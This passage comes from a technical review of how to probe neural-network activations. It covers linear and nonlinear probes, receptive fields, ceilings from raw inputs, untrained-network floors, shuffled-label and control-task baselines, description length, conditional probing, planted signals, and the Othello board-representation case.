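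In the bottom row, the full nonlinear network is usually too large to train, so an attention probe or small transformer replaces it. Even the single-query attention probe belongs in the nonlinear column, because its attention weights depend on the activations. The strictly linear global probe, which has separate weights for each of the 196 positions, is worth running alongside it.

The order of the nonlinear step and the aggregation also matters. Suppose a feature is +1 at one patch and −1 at another. The average is 0, so a network that receives only the average cannot distinguish this picture from one in which both values are 0. A network applied to each patch before averaging can take absolute values, which gives the two pictures different averages. The multilayer probes of Kramár and colleagues act before averaging, while many others act after it, so "an MLP probe with mean pooling" can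 refer to either of two quite different families.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues used the same one-hidden-layer classifier with each method they tested for reading out a small target. The differences between their main scores therefore come from access to the patches, not from the size of the classifier.

### A readout grid for DNA models

Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026), in *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, built a related grid of probes for networks trained on DNA. For each network, they combined the vectors of a sequence in several ways: the average, the maximum of each coordinate, the summary or last position where one existed, an average weighted by exp(‖hᵢ‖), and an average of the few longest vectors. They paired each method with two classifiers, logistic regression and a network with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units.

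The tasks differed in how much they depended on local detail. Promoters, the stretches where a cell starts to copy a gene, can often be recognised from the overall composition of the sequence. Splice sites, where the cell cuts the copy, depend on exact letters at exact places. Datta and colleagues compared each probe's score with the score after fine-tuning, which trains the network itself on the task. Across four networks, the probes reached 95 to 100% of the fine-tuned score on promoters and, on average, 60 to 88% on splice sites.

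The lower end of the splice range is doubtful because the network HyenaDNA scores 0.475 on one splice task in the main comparison but 0.736 on the same task in the comparison of readouts. With the higher score, the average recovery would be about 69% instead of 60%, which would still leave a substantial gap.

The best readout depended heavily on the network. A readout other than the plain average did best on 13 of 18 tasks for HyenaDNA and 14 of 18 for the Nucleotide Transformer, but on only 2 of 18 for GENERATOR-v2. Results for nonlinear classifiers also varied by network. Across seven representative tasks, the best combination included a nonlinear classifier on all seven for HyenaDNA and on three for a network called Omni-DNA.

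Datta and colleagues picked these winners on the test data, which inflates the best score. They repeated the selection for HyenaDNA on separate validation data, chose the same combination on four of seven tasks, and got nearly the same results. On the hardest splice task, the weighted average and the plain average were effectively tied, at 0.5243 and 0.5240.

In the grid, neither a different fixed summary nor a modest nonlinear classifier closes the splice gap, but the information may still be present. Each readout reduces the sequence to one vector before the classifier receives it, and none learns which positions to weight, because the weighted average depends only on the lengths of the vectors. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that attention probes or probes of individual tokens might recover more. The network DNABERT-2 scored 95.3 on the hardest splice task after fine-tuning, against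 49.6 for the frozen probe, but this does not establish that the frozen network already had the information, because fine-tuning can make a network compute things it did not compute before.

### One position can contain global content

A probe's receptive field is measured in activation positions, but the activations at those positions can depend on a larger area of the image. Because attention moves information between patches, the vector at one patch may depend on all 196 patches after a single layer.

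Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, tested this kind of encoder with the one-position probes described above, which have 769 and about 197,000 parameters. The probes predicted whether a patch overlapped the boundary of an object, which is a local property, and the patch's average distance from the camera. Judging distance usually requires information from the rest of the scene, such as the size of the furniture or the way the walls converge.

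Before the first attention layer, a patch's vector contains only information about its own pixels and its position in the grid. At that point, the linear probe's average distance error was 1.13 metres. At layers 5 and 8 it was 0.88 metres, though the probe still read only one vector. With an untrained copy of the network, the error never fell below about 1.07 metres, so the improvement depends on what the encoder learned to gather from other patches.

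For boundaries, Sanghavi used average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.34 for a random one on these test pictures. The linear probe's score rose from 0.456 before any attention to 0.833 at layer 5. The score also rose on the untrained network, from 0.392 to about 0.60, which suggests that even random mixing of neighbouring patches helps find edges. Sanghavi concludes that the encoder represents edges two to three layers before depth. The scores support this only weakly, because the depth error was almost the same at layer 5 as at layer 8.

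Encoders vary widely in how much global content a single position contains. *SiamJEPA* (2026) describes a linear probe trained to recognise ImageNet categories from the average of all 196 patch vectors. When given the vector of one random patch instead, the probe was 54.2% accurate on one encoder, 30.0% on another and 1.8% on a third, although its accuracy on the third was 68.2% with the full average. The probe was never trained on single vectors, so these figures are better for ranking the encoders than for measuring what a patch contains.

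An encoder may already have gathered information from neighbouring positions into each vector, so a successful one-position probe does not show that a property is local. This may also be the reason when a convolution does no better than a one-position probe.

### Starting a larger probe from a smaller one

Sanghavi also found that a larger probe did worse than a smaller one. At the last layer, the nonlinear probe had a distance error of 1.26 metres, compared with 0.99 for the linear probe. Sanghavi takes the linear probes' advantage as evidence that depth is mainly represented linearly. But the larger probe may have overfitted, in which case the activations could also contain nonlinear information about depth.

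Spiridonov and colleagues avoid part of this problem by building the linear solution into the larger decoder:

f(h) = Wh + b + W₂·GELU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂,

where GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. They first compute the best linear W and b exactly, by least squares. Then they set W₂ and b₂ to zero and W₁ to random values, so the nonlinear part initially contributes nothing and the decoder starts with exactly the linear score. Training can still change W₂, because the random W₁ gives it something to work with. If W₁ and b₁ were also zero, neither matrix would receive a signal to change.

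With early stopping, the auditor keeps the version that scores best on validation data. The starting point is one of the candidates, so the larger probe cannot score lower than the linear one on those data, though it may still do slightly worse on new test data.

The same idea works for receptive fields. A 3-by-3 convolution with the linear probe's weights at its centre and zeros elsewhere gives the same predictions as the linear probe. A 5-by-5 convolution can start as the trained 3-by-3 one with a border of zeros. For a property of one patch, a global probe can receive both that patch's vector and the attention summary,

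s = w·hₚ + w′·z + b,

and start from the linear solution with w′ = 0 and a small random query. More generally, the auditor can add any new branch to a trained probe and set the branch's output weights to zero.

Spiridonov and colleagues tried nonlinear parts 1, 4 and 16 times as wide as the number of channels in the layer. They wanted the last increase in width to change R² by less than 0.01 in at least 80% of 60 cases, but only 63% met this standard. All 21 cases in which the layer did not compress its input met it, compared with 44% of the others.

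### Practical choices

**Layers.** Sanghavi probed all 13 sets of activations, from the initial patch vectors to the last layer. The boundary score fell from 0.833 at layer 5 to 0.617 at the last layer, where the untrained network scored 0.593. An auditor who tested only the last layer would have found almost no learned information about boundaries. In the DNA study, the best layer of the Nucleotide Transformer was 64% accurate on the hardest splice task, compared with about 60% for the last layer, so the choice of layer explained little of the gap. Probing a learned weighted average of all layers takes less compute than probing each one. Tenney and colleagues found that this method improved results by an average of one to three points over combining only the top layer with the initial word vectors.

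**Data size.** The number of labelled positions can greatly overstate the amount of independent data. Sanghavi's 200 training pictures for boundaries contain 39,200 patches, but many of those patches show the same objects. This hardly matters for some purposes. When Spiridonov and colleagues drew 50,000 training patches from as few as 3,125 pictures instead of 50,000, R² changed by at most 0.0034. But their linear decoder reconstructed a layer's input, so every patch supplied a new target. If the label is the same for a whole picture, 16 patches from it still supply only one label. Lee and colleagues note that the same information may be accessible with very different amounts of data, so it makes sense to train each probe on a quarter, half and all of the examples. If the score is still rising when the probe uses all of them, it needs more data before anyone can interpret a low result.

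**Regularisation and training.** EleutherAI tried four strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and compared them by cross-validation within the training set. Simple probes should be trained as carefully as large ones, because a badly trained linear probe can make information seem nonlinear or spread out. When EleutherAI used a better optimiser, its linear probes of the average improved and the advantage of its attention probes shrank. The auditor should also put the activations on a common scale, using averages and spreads from the training set only.

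Related samples belong on the same side of the train-test split. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes splitting whole sequences 80/20 before separating them into positions, so that no position from a test sequence appears in training. If the auditor shuffled positions first, the probe could recognise a sequence from its other tokens and repeat a memorised label, even if no example appeared twice. Labels can leak in the same way between patches of one picture, edited copies of a photograph, or several scans of one patient.

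**Selection.** Four receptive fields, two capacities, 13 layers and four strengths of weight decay make 416 candidate probes. If all of them performed at chance and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 57% on a balanced test set of 400 examples. The auditor should therefore choose a probe on validation data and use the test data once, for that probe. Probes trained from different random starting points also count as separate candidates. Kramár and colleagues found that results varied considerably between starting points, especially for nonlinear probes, and that choosing among many of them on validation data also improved the test results.

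## Controls that show what a score is worth

A probe might score an R² of 0.12 because the network's input contains little more information about the target, or because the probe misses most of the information about it in the activations. To distinguish these cases, an auditor estimates how well any model could predict the target from the input (the ceiling) and how well a probe does without anything the network learned (the floor). The auditor also tests how strong a signal must be before the probe detects it.

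### Ceilings from the raw input

To set a ceiling for the probe's score, the auditor trains a strong model to predict the property directly from the network's input, using the probe's train-test split. This prevents the auditor from attributing a low score to the network when the input never contained the information.

Tan and colleagues did this for their simulated robot finger. Their estimator was a GRU, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time. It received the same 16 steps of observations as the networks they probed. The table gives R² for three hidden properties on stretches where the finger touched the object.

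| What the predictor read | Predictor | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GRU | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| Video, touch and finger motion | GRU | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Video, touch and finger motion | Linear | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Activations of a network given video | Linear probe | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Activations of a network given all three | Linear probe | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
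| The same, but also trained to predict touch and finger motion | Linear probe | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Two of the networks scored about zero on stiffness, for different reasons. One received only video, from which the GRU could not recover stiffness either, so we can't infer from its score what training did to the network. The other also received touch readings, from which the GRU recovered stiffness with an R² of 0.78. A small nonlinear probe scored zero on that network too, so the network either discarded the information or stored it in a form that neither probe could read.

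The ceiling depends on the model that estimates it. With a linear model, the ceiling for stiffness would have been 0.20, well below the 0.50 that a linear probe later reached on the third network's activations. The auditor should therefore use the strongest available model for the ceiling, even if the probe is linear. Even the GRU's scores are not true upper bounds. When Tan and colleagues trained one network with the correct values of the hidden properties as extra targets, a linear probe recovered drag with an R² of 0.46, compared with the GRU's 0.41. The network had no additional observations, so the GRU must have missed some of the information about drag in the observations it had.

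A researcher who knows the process that generated the data can calculate an exact ceiling for a probe's score. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move among hidden states and emit a visible symbol from each. In the hardest version, an ideal observer who knew the whole process could identify which of the four states was current only 38.0% of the time. A linear probe scored 37.0%, which is low in absolute terms but leaves almost no room for a better probe to improve. When the property belongs to one small part of the input, a probe that is given the location can provide another kind of ceiling.

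### Untrained networks as floors

To estimate the floor for a probe's score, the auditor makes a copy of the network with fresh random weights, runs it on the same inputs and trains the same probe at the same site. Any information that probe picks up comes from the input and the architecture, because the copy is untrained. The score can vary with the random weights, so several copies give a better estimate than one.

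In the hidden Markov experiments, a linear probe predicted an ideal observer's beliefs: the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Its R² was 0.925 when the symbols revealed the state fairly clearly, 0.849 in a medium version and 0.777 in the hardest. An untrained transformer gave almost the same results, so these scores don't by themselves show that the trained transformers had learned to track the hidden state. The errors in the table are Kullback–Leibler divergences from the ideal beliefs, so lower is better. They are comparable only within a row, because the beliefs vary less when the symbols are less informative.

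| Version | R², trained | Error, trained | Error, untrained | Error, last four symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.777 | 0.00294 | 0.00293 | 0.000401 |

Abdullah X concluded that the beliefs were accessible but that the probe gave no reliable evidence of learning. This is probably because the ideal beliefs depend mostly on the last few symbols, and even random attention mixes recent symbols into each position. But the trained transformers predicted the next symbol almost as well as the ideal observer, so they may well compute something like these beliefs.

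An untrained network can also score higher than a trained one. In *Shared Is Not Enough*, Kakati (2026) trained small image encoders on simulated particle showers and probed for a variable that describes each shower's shape. The score was the reduction in median error compared with always guessing the median, which had an error of 0.665. Encoders trained with SimCLR, which learns by matching two views of the same scene, had a median score of 0.153. Default I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the representations of hidden image regions, had a median of 0.061, or 0.233 with a wider predictor. Untrained encoders had a median of 0.310, higher than any trained encoder's score.

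Kakati's main conclusion, that a wider predictor makes shape more readable, compares trained encoders with each other, so the floor does not affect it. But the floor does mean we can't say that training made the encoders expose the shape variable to this probe. A probe of the raw image patches, the ceiling here, scored 0.322, which is within the range of the untrained encoders, so training could easily have lowered the score but could hardly have raised it.

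Kakati could not tell whether training had removed the shape information or only made it harder to read. A much smaller probe gave a different ranking, with a median of 0.074 for untrained encoders and 0.154 for the wider I-JEPA. The small probe was still improving on the untrained encoders when its training stopped, so 0.074 is too low by an unknown amount. Still, the reversal suggests that some encoder training makes part of the information easier for a small probe to use while reducing the total that a larger probe recovers.

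A high score from an untrained network can also help to explain a low score after training. Using recordings of a real robot, Tan and colleagues probed networks for the force at the robot's wrist, which was one of the inputs. On tasks not used in training, the R² was 0.91 for the untrained network, −0.16 for the network trained without force among its prediction targets, and 0.88 for the network trained with it. The architecture can pass the information along without training, so the low score must be a result of training, although the information could have been either lost or changed in form.

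### Why random features support linear decoding

A linear probe can often do well on random activations because a random nonlinear layer computes many different functions of its input, which the probe can combine into the target function. For example, no linear rule can compute the exclusive-or of two bits from the bits themselves. The four possible pairs form the corners of a square, but a random nonlinear layer can move them so that they no longer lie in one plane. A linear rule can then give them any labels, including those of exclusive-or.

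*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, by Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, states the general result. Let z(x) be a property that is smooth enough for the type of random features in question, and let f(x) be the vector of random features. For any error ε > 0, a sufficiently wide random layer will, with high probability, have some linear map W for which

E‖W f(x) − z(x)‖² ≤ ε.

In one simulation, two hidden numbers passed through random cosine functions and then a random two-layer network. A linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly once that network was about 100 units wide.

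The theorem does not give the width a real network needs, so the auditor has to measure the floor. Kutluozen and colleagues probed the image encoder DINOv3 for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. The R² was 0.88 for the trained encoder and 0.33 for a random one, but both probes had the same penalty on large weights. Random features vary less, so a probe needs larger weights to use them, and the fixed penalty limited those weights. When the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation, the random encoder's R² rose to 0.66.

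The floor's probe therefore needs its own tuning and may also need more training time. Kakati's probes of the final trained encoders reached their best validation score within 5,400 steps, while probes of untrained encoders took 11,700 to 39,300. A limit of 10,000 steps would have left the trained scores unchanged and made the floor look lower than it was.

Kutluozen and colleagues also recommend the reverse test, predicting the activations from the property. If the property explains much of the variance in the activations, it is a major part of the representation and not just one of many things a linear map could extract. This reverse R² was 0.18 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for a random encoder. It doesn't replace the ordinary probe, because on two standard test image sets, dSprites and MPI3D, the pretrained encoder had a lower reverse R² than its random copy even though it did better on ordinary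 decoding.

### Shuffled labels and surface baselines

In a shuffled-label control, the auditor randomly reassigns the training labels and retrains the probe. The score should be near chance. A higher score means that something other than a real link between activations and labels is helping the probe. Repeating the shuffle shows how much scores vary by luck. Without a real link, a probe trained on the true labels would score higher than all of 99 shuffled runs at most 1% of the time.

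The shuffle has to match the error the auditor wants to catch. To test for leaks between patches of the same picture, the auditor should give each picture a single shuffled label and score the probe against those labels. A probe that recognises pictures from the training set will then beat chance. Shuffling each patch separately would hide this leak, because patches from the same picture would no longer share a label.

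In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used shuffled labels in a study of language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In one experiment, they used a probe to predict which of three answer options the model was about to mention. With shuffled labels, the probe should have been right a third of the time, but it was right 42.6% of the time. Models tend to discuss options in order, so some options were more common than others at the probed positions, and shuffling does not change how common they are. The researchers withheld their verdict on that experiment. The shuffled score would have been a fairer baseline than one third, and the probe's 79.4% accuracy on the real labels was still far above it.

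A shuffled-label control cannot show whether the network learned anything. Abdullah X also grouped the transformers' activations into four clusters and used them to estimate how the hidden process moved between states. In the easy version, the trained transformer's error was 0.114 with real cluster labels and 0.379 with shuffled ones, but the untrained transformer's error was almost as low, at 0.120. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version, where the error was 0.221, compared with 0.271 for the untrained transformer.

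A surface baseline tests whether the property can be predicted from the text without the network. The auditor can train a model on the question alone, on word counts or on the last few tokens, or use a simple rule. Han and colleagues predicted a model's eventual answer to multiple-choice questions by copying the option letter it had mentioned most recently. Compared with always guessing the most common letter, this rule was 17.5 percentage points more accurate and their probe was 62.8 points more accurate, so the probe was not just repeating recent text.

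Surface baselines are also useful when the probe scores low. In the hardest version of the hidden Markov task, a linear model that took the last four symbols as input had about one seventh the error of the probe on the trained network. So the input contained information that the probe failed to recover from the activations.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A strong probe can succeed by learning the task itself, for instance by memorising that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. Hewitt and Liang measure this ability with a control task. They assign each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as in the real task, and use that tag wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always count as a verb and "eat" always as an adjective. No grammatical rule produces these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

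Suppose there are ten equally common tags and 95% of the words in the test text also occurred in training. A probe that memorised the tag of every training word would get those 95% right and guess a tenth of the rest correctly, for an accuracy of 95.5%. A probe that could not recognise words would get 10%.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang's linear and nonlinear probes, which were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, read activations from ELMo, an early language model. On the random tags, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the nonlinear one 92.8%, so their selectivities were

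97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 and 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5.

The nonlinear probe could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not improve selectivity.

Selectivity can also change how an auditor interprets a layer that scores no better than an untrained baseline. With a nonlinear probe, ELMo's second layer scored 97.0% on parts of speech, and an untrained layer on top of ELMo's word vectors scored 97.1%. But the second layer's selectivity was 8.8, compared with 1.6 for the untrained layer. With linear probes the difference was larger, at 31.4 and 20.6. Word identity was harder to extract from the second layer, so the probe probably relied more on grammatical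 information that the network had computed. An auditor who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the second layer contained nothing the network had learned about grammar from context.

The control task can also help diagnose a low score. If a probe learns thousands of random word tags from the same activations but fails on the real property, the probe is unlikely to be broken or to have far too little data.

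Random labels can also depend on features other than vocabulary that the probe might recognise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the solution when inserted into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position in the reasoning. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the second control, with average AUC gains of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models tested, so they did not rely on position alone.

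Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is too unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model just memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. Its prompt-based method scored 74.48% on the random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. Random tags are easier to learn from activations that clearly identify words, so control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore best for comparing different probes on the same activations, and comparisons between layers, like the one above, are less certain.

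### Description length

Accuracy does not show how much data or how complicated a probe it took to reach a score. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, by Voita and Titov, measures this effort in bits. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. If there are K possible labels, the total length is

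L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to i.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits because no probe has been trained yet. If the later blocks take 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 bits per label, the total is 100 + 50 + 60 + 60 = 270 bits. A probe that learns more slowly might need 0.95, 0.8 and 0.4 bits per label, for a total of 595. The two could reach the same accuracy with enough data, but the slower one has a longer code because it needs far more examples to get there.

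Description length was more sensible than accuracy as a measure for ELMo's word vectors, which contain no context. A nonlinear probe was 93.7% accurate on real parts of speech and 96.3% accurate on random tags, which would suggest that the vectors represent the random tags better. The description lengths were 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy favoured the random tags in eight, while description length favoured the real tags in all ten.

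Voita and Titov's second method directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits to encode than they save. After this pruning, the probe for real tags had 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers, and the probe for random tags had 214 and 137.

Description length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does, though not in every case. For parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8% with ELMo's first layer and 95.7% with a random version, but the random version needed 53% more bits. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the result for ELMo's second layer depended on the method. The block method gave a shorter code for the trained network (55,000 bits compared with 65,000), while the pruning method gave a slightly shorter one for the random network.

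### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline score from a probe's score can hide information. Suppose a property has four equally common values, determined by two independent bits. The baseline contains only the first bit, and the activations contain only the second. A probe gets 1 bit of usable information from each, so the difference is 0, even though the activations contain the bit that the baseline lacks.

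Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline B together with the activations Z, and the other receives B with zeros in place of the activations. The difference between their scores estimates

I_V(Z→Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,Z).

In the example, the first probe gets 2 bits and the second gets 1, so the activations add 1 bit.

The baseline can be a word's vector before the network adds any context. Hewitt and colleagues used this baseline to test ELMo with linear probes. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about part of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent drop between the layers came from losing information that the word vectors already had. In RoBERTa, a language model with twelve layers above its word vectors, part-of-speech information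 from context persisted into much deeper layers than simple subtraction suggested. For named entities and sentiment, both methods showed the same pattern across layers.

Conditional probing matters most to an auditor when a deep layer scores below a baseline. The layer may have lost information that was obvious from the input while keeping or adding other information, and conditional probing can detect what it added.

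### Planted signals

An auditor can test a probe's sensitivity by adding known information to the activations and checking whether the probe finds it. Han and colleagues did this to interpret a low score. They gave language models DecisionDepth, a set of artificial reasoning puzzles with several candidate answers, and kept only the runs that ended in a correct answer. They then probed the activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the upcoming wrong candidate 96.6% of the time. A probe of the same design identified the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, with chance at 18.6%.

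The success on the upcoming word shows that the activations and the training procedure were usable, but the eventual answer might still have been too faint for the probe. The researchers therefore added the vector of the correct answer to each activation,

h′ = h + αe,

where e is the vector and α is the dose, and retrained the probe. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same puzzles and Qwen on logical-deduction questions from the public benchmark BIG-Bench Hard.

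| Model and task | Chance | No signal added | One-tenth dose | Full dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DecisionDepth | 18.6% | 22.1% | 31.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama, DecisionDepth | 19.2% | 24.0% | 28.9% | 86.7% |
| Qwen, BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 16.6% | 17.7% | 87.9% |

On DecisionDepth, the probe recovered a one-tenth dose in both models, so it would probably have detected a natural signal of that strength in the same form. On BIG-Bench Hard, the probe stayed at chance with a one-tenth dose, so a natural signal of that size could be present despite the low score. Testing only the full dose would have overstated the probe's sensitivity there.

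Even on DecisionDepth, the result does not show that the answer was absent, because the researchers planted the signal along one direction they chose, and the model might encode its eventual answer differently. An auditor who suspects a nonlinear or spread-out encoding should plant signals of that kind too. Real activations are better for this than artificial ones because they contain the competing information that makes a weak signal hard to find.

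A planted signal can also show that a test is uninformative before anyone interprets its result. Han and colleagues probed Qwen for its eventual answer to MMLU exam questions before it began to reason. In their first attempt, the probe failed to recover even the planted answers because the vectors of the answer options were too similar. They recorded the attempt as uninformative and replaced the options' vectors with four fixed codes, one for each position in the list. The probe then recovered 88.2% of the planted answers at a one-tenth dose. On the natural activations, it scored 26.6%, with chance at 25%. They reported only that they had not detected the answer, without claiming that it was absent.

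Han and colleagues separately tested whether a larger probe would find more information. They trained four probes, the largest with 6.3 million parameters, on Qwen's DecisionDepth activations from before the reasoning began. Training accuracy rose with probe size from 0.300 to 0.959, but held-out accuracy stayed between 0.157 and 0.193, with chance at 0.176. The larger probes memorised their training examples and learned nothing that transferred to new ones. Limited probe capacity is therefore a less likely explanation for the low score at that site. The test did not cover the later positions in the table, where a larger probe might behave differently.

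All these controls assume that the probe trained properly. In a follow-up to DecisionDepth, Han and colleagues used an attention probe that read all the reasoning so far, and most of their probes for the next candidate failed to train. In a preliminary check with Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 lowered their training loss. With the larger Qwen3-8B, one probe at each of the two layers ended with a higher training loss than it started with. The simpler probe had read the next candidate from Qwen3.5-4B almost perfectly, though at different positions and with different settings. Han and colleagues did not calculate accuracies for the failed runs, so that nobody would mistake them for evidence that the information was missing.

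## Information present at one position but not linearly

Suppose a linear probe of one position scores at chance, while a small nonlinear probe of the same vectors predicts the property on new examples and beats its controls. Then the information must be present at that position. The linear probe may have failed because of how the network arranges its activations, but the auditor's choice of label or poor training of the linear probe can produce the same pattern.

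### Distance from a centre

A linear probe measures only how far a vector lies along one direction, so it misses a property that depends on distance from a centre. For example, suppose the vectors have two coordinates. Inputs with the property lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and inputs without it lie evenly around a circle of radius 3, both centred on (0, 0). In both groups, every vector is as common as its opposite. A random input with the property therefore scores higher than a random input without it exactly half the time, so every linear probe has an AUC of 0.5.

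A linear rule can still do better than chance. The rule "yes if x is below 1" correctly classifies the whole inner circle and 39% of the outer one, for an accuracy of 70%, and no straight line does better. Training a logistic probe would not produce this rule, because log loss is lowest when all the weights are zero, as with the exclusive-or.

The squared distance x² + y² is 1 on the inner circle and 9 on the outer one, so a quadratic probe with a threshold of 5 makes no mistakes. A network with four hidden units is enough too:

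ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y) = |x| + |y|.

This sum lies between 1 and 1.41 on the inner circle and between 3 and 4.24 on the outer one.

A network can store two properties along a single direction. If the activation along that direction is −3, −1, 1 or 3, its sign can represent one property and its size another. A linear probe can classify the sign perfectly but has an AUC of 0.5 for the size. A direction that cleanly encodes one property linearly may therefore also encode another that a linear probe misses.

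Auditors can also accidentally destroy this kind of information by scaling every vector to the same length before probing, as many pipelines do. This would put the two circles on top of each other, so it helps to run the nonlinear probe on the unscaled vectors as well.

### The Othello board

A linear probe can't read a product of two features, for much the same reason that it can't read an exclusive-or. The best-known example is the Othello network that Lee and colleagues describe in their survey. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour.

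*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, never a board, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. The paper then used probes to predict, from the vector at the latest move, whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the range of the probes' error rates across the eight layers.

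| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Trained | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

About 47% of the squares in the data were occupied. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed disc colours at random would be wrong 23.5% of the time, so the linear probe had learned very little about colour, while the nonlinear probe had clearly learned it. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form. When they changed the activations so that the nonlinear probe output a different disc on one square, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

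The following year, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network represented the board linearly, and that reading it did not need a nonlinear probe if the labels were changed. It labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives the accuracy of linear probes with these labels at each layer. Accuracy rises from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last three, slightly higher than the nonlinear probe's accuracy with the old labels.

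The arithmetic is short. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour, with black as 1 and white as −1, is then

c = m × t.

If the activations contain m along some direction, a linear probe trained only on black's turns or only on white's can read the colour from that direction, with opposite signs in the two cases. When the training data mix the two, the signs cancel and the linear probe learns nothing about colour from m. The nonlinear probe had presumably learned to multiply m by t.

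It makes sense for the network to compute m, because it has to predict moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it. With m, the network can apply the same rule on every turn.

Later work suggests that other networks also learn the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board, with very similar features.

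### Choosing the label

An auditor with only the first linear probe might have concluded that the network didn't represent the colours of the discs. The network had the information, but the auditor's label combined it with whose turn it was. An auditor can detect this by splitting the examples by a second variable, such as whose turn it is, and training a separate linear probe on each group. If both probes succeed but their weights point in opposite directions, the label is probably the product of that variable and a feature the network encodes linearly.

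A network can also encode a numerical quantity in a form that a linear probe can't fully recover. Suppose it stores an object's angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. No linear function of the two coordinates returns θ, because the angle jumps from 360 degrees to 0 where the circle closes. If the angles are evenly spread, the best linear probe for θ has an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61, while linear probes for cos θ and sin θ would be perfect. Each alternative label an auditor tries, such as cos θ, counts as another candidate when selecting a probe.

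Changing the scale of a label can matter as well. Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, studied CLAP, a network that turns a sound clip into 512 numbers. One of their properties was the spectral centroid, the average frequency of a sound weighted by the strength of each frequency. They predicted it in hertz and also in semitones, which is a logarithmic scale:

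semitones = 12 log₂(hertz / 440).

The two labels contain the same information, but the linear probe's R² differed greatly between them. The nonlinear column gives the better result from two nonlinear probes.

| Sounds | Clips | Hertz, linear | Hertz, nonlinear | Semitones, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmastered songs | 34,000 | Below −1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Speech | 44,000 | Below −1 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
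| White noise | 100,000 | Below −1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Single notes | 306,000 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Mastered songs | 525,000 | −0.06 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Linear probes recovered reverberation and loudness much more easily, with an R² of at least 0.67 on every dataset. Martel and colleagues conclude that the spectral centroid generally lies on a curve that a linear probe cannot recover.

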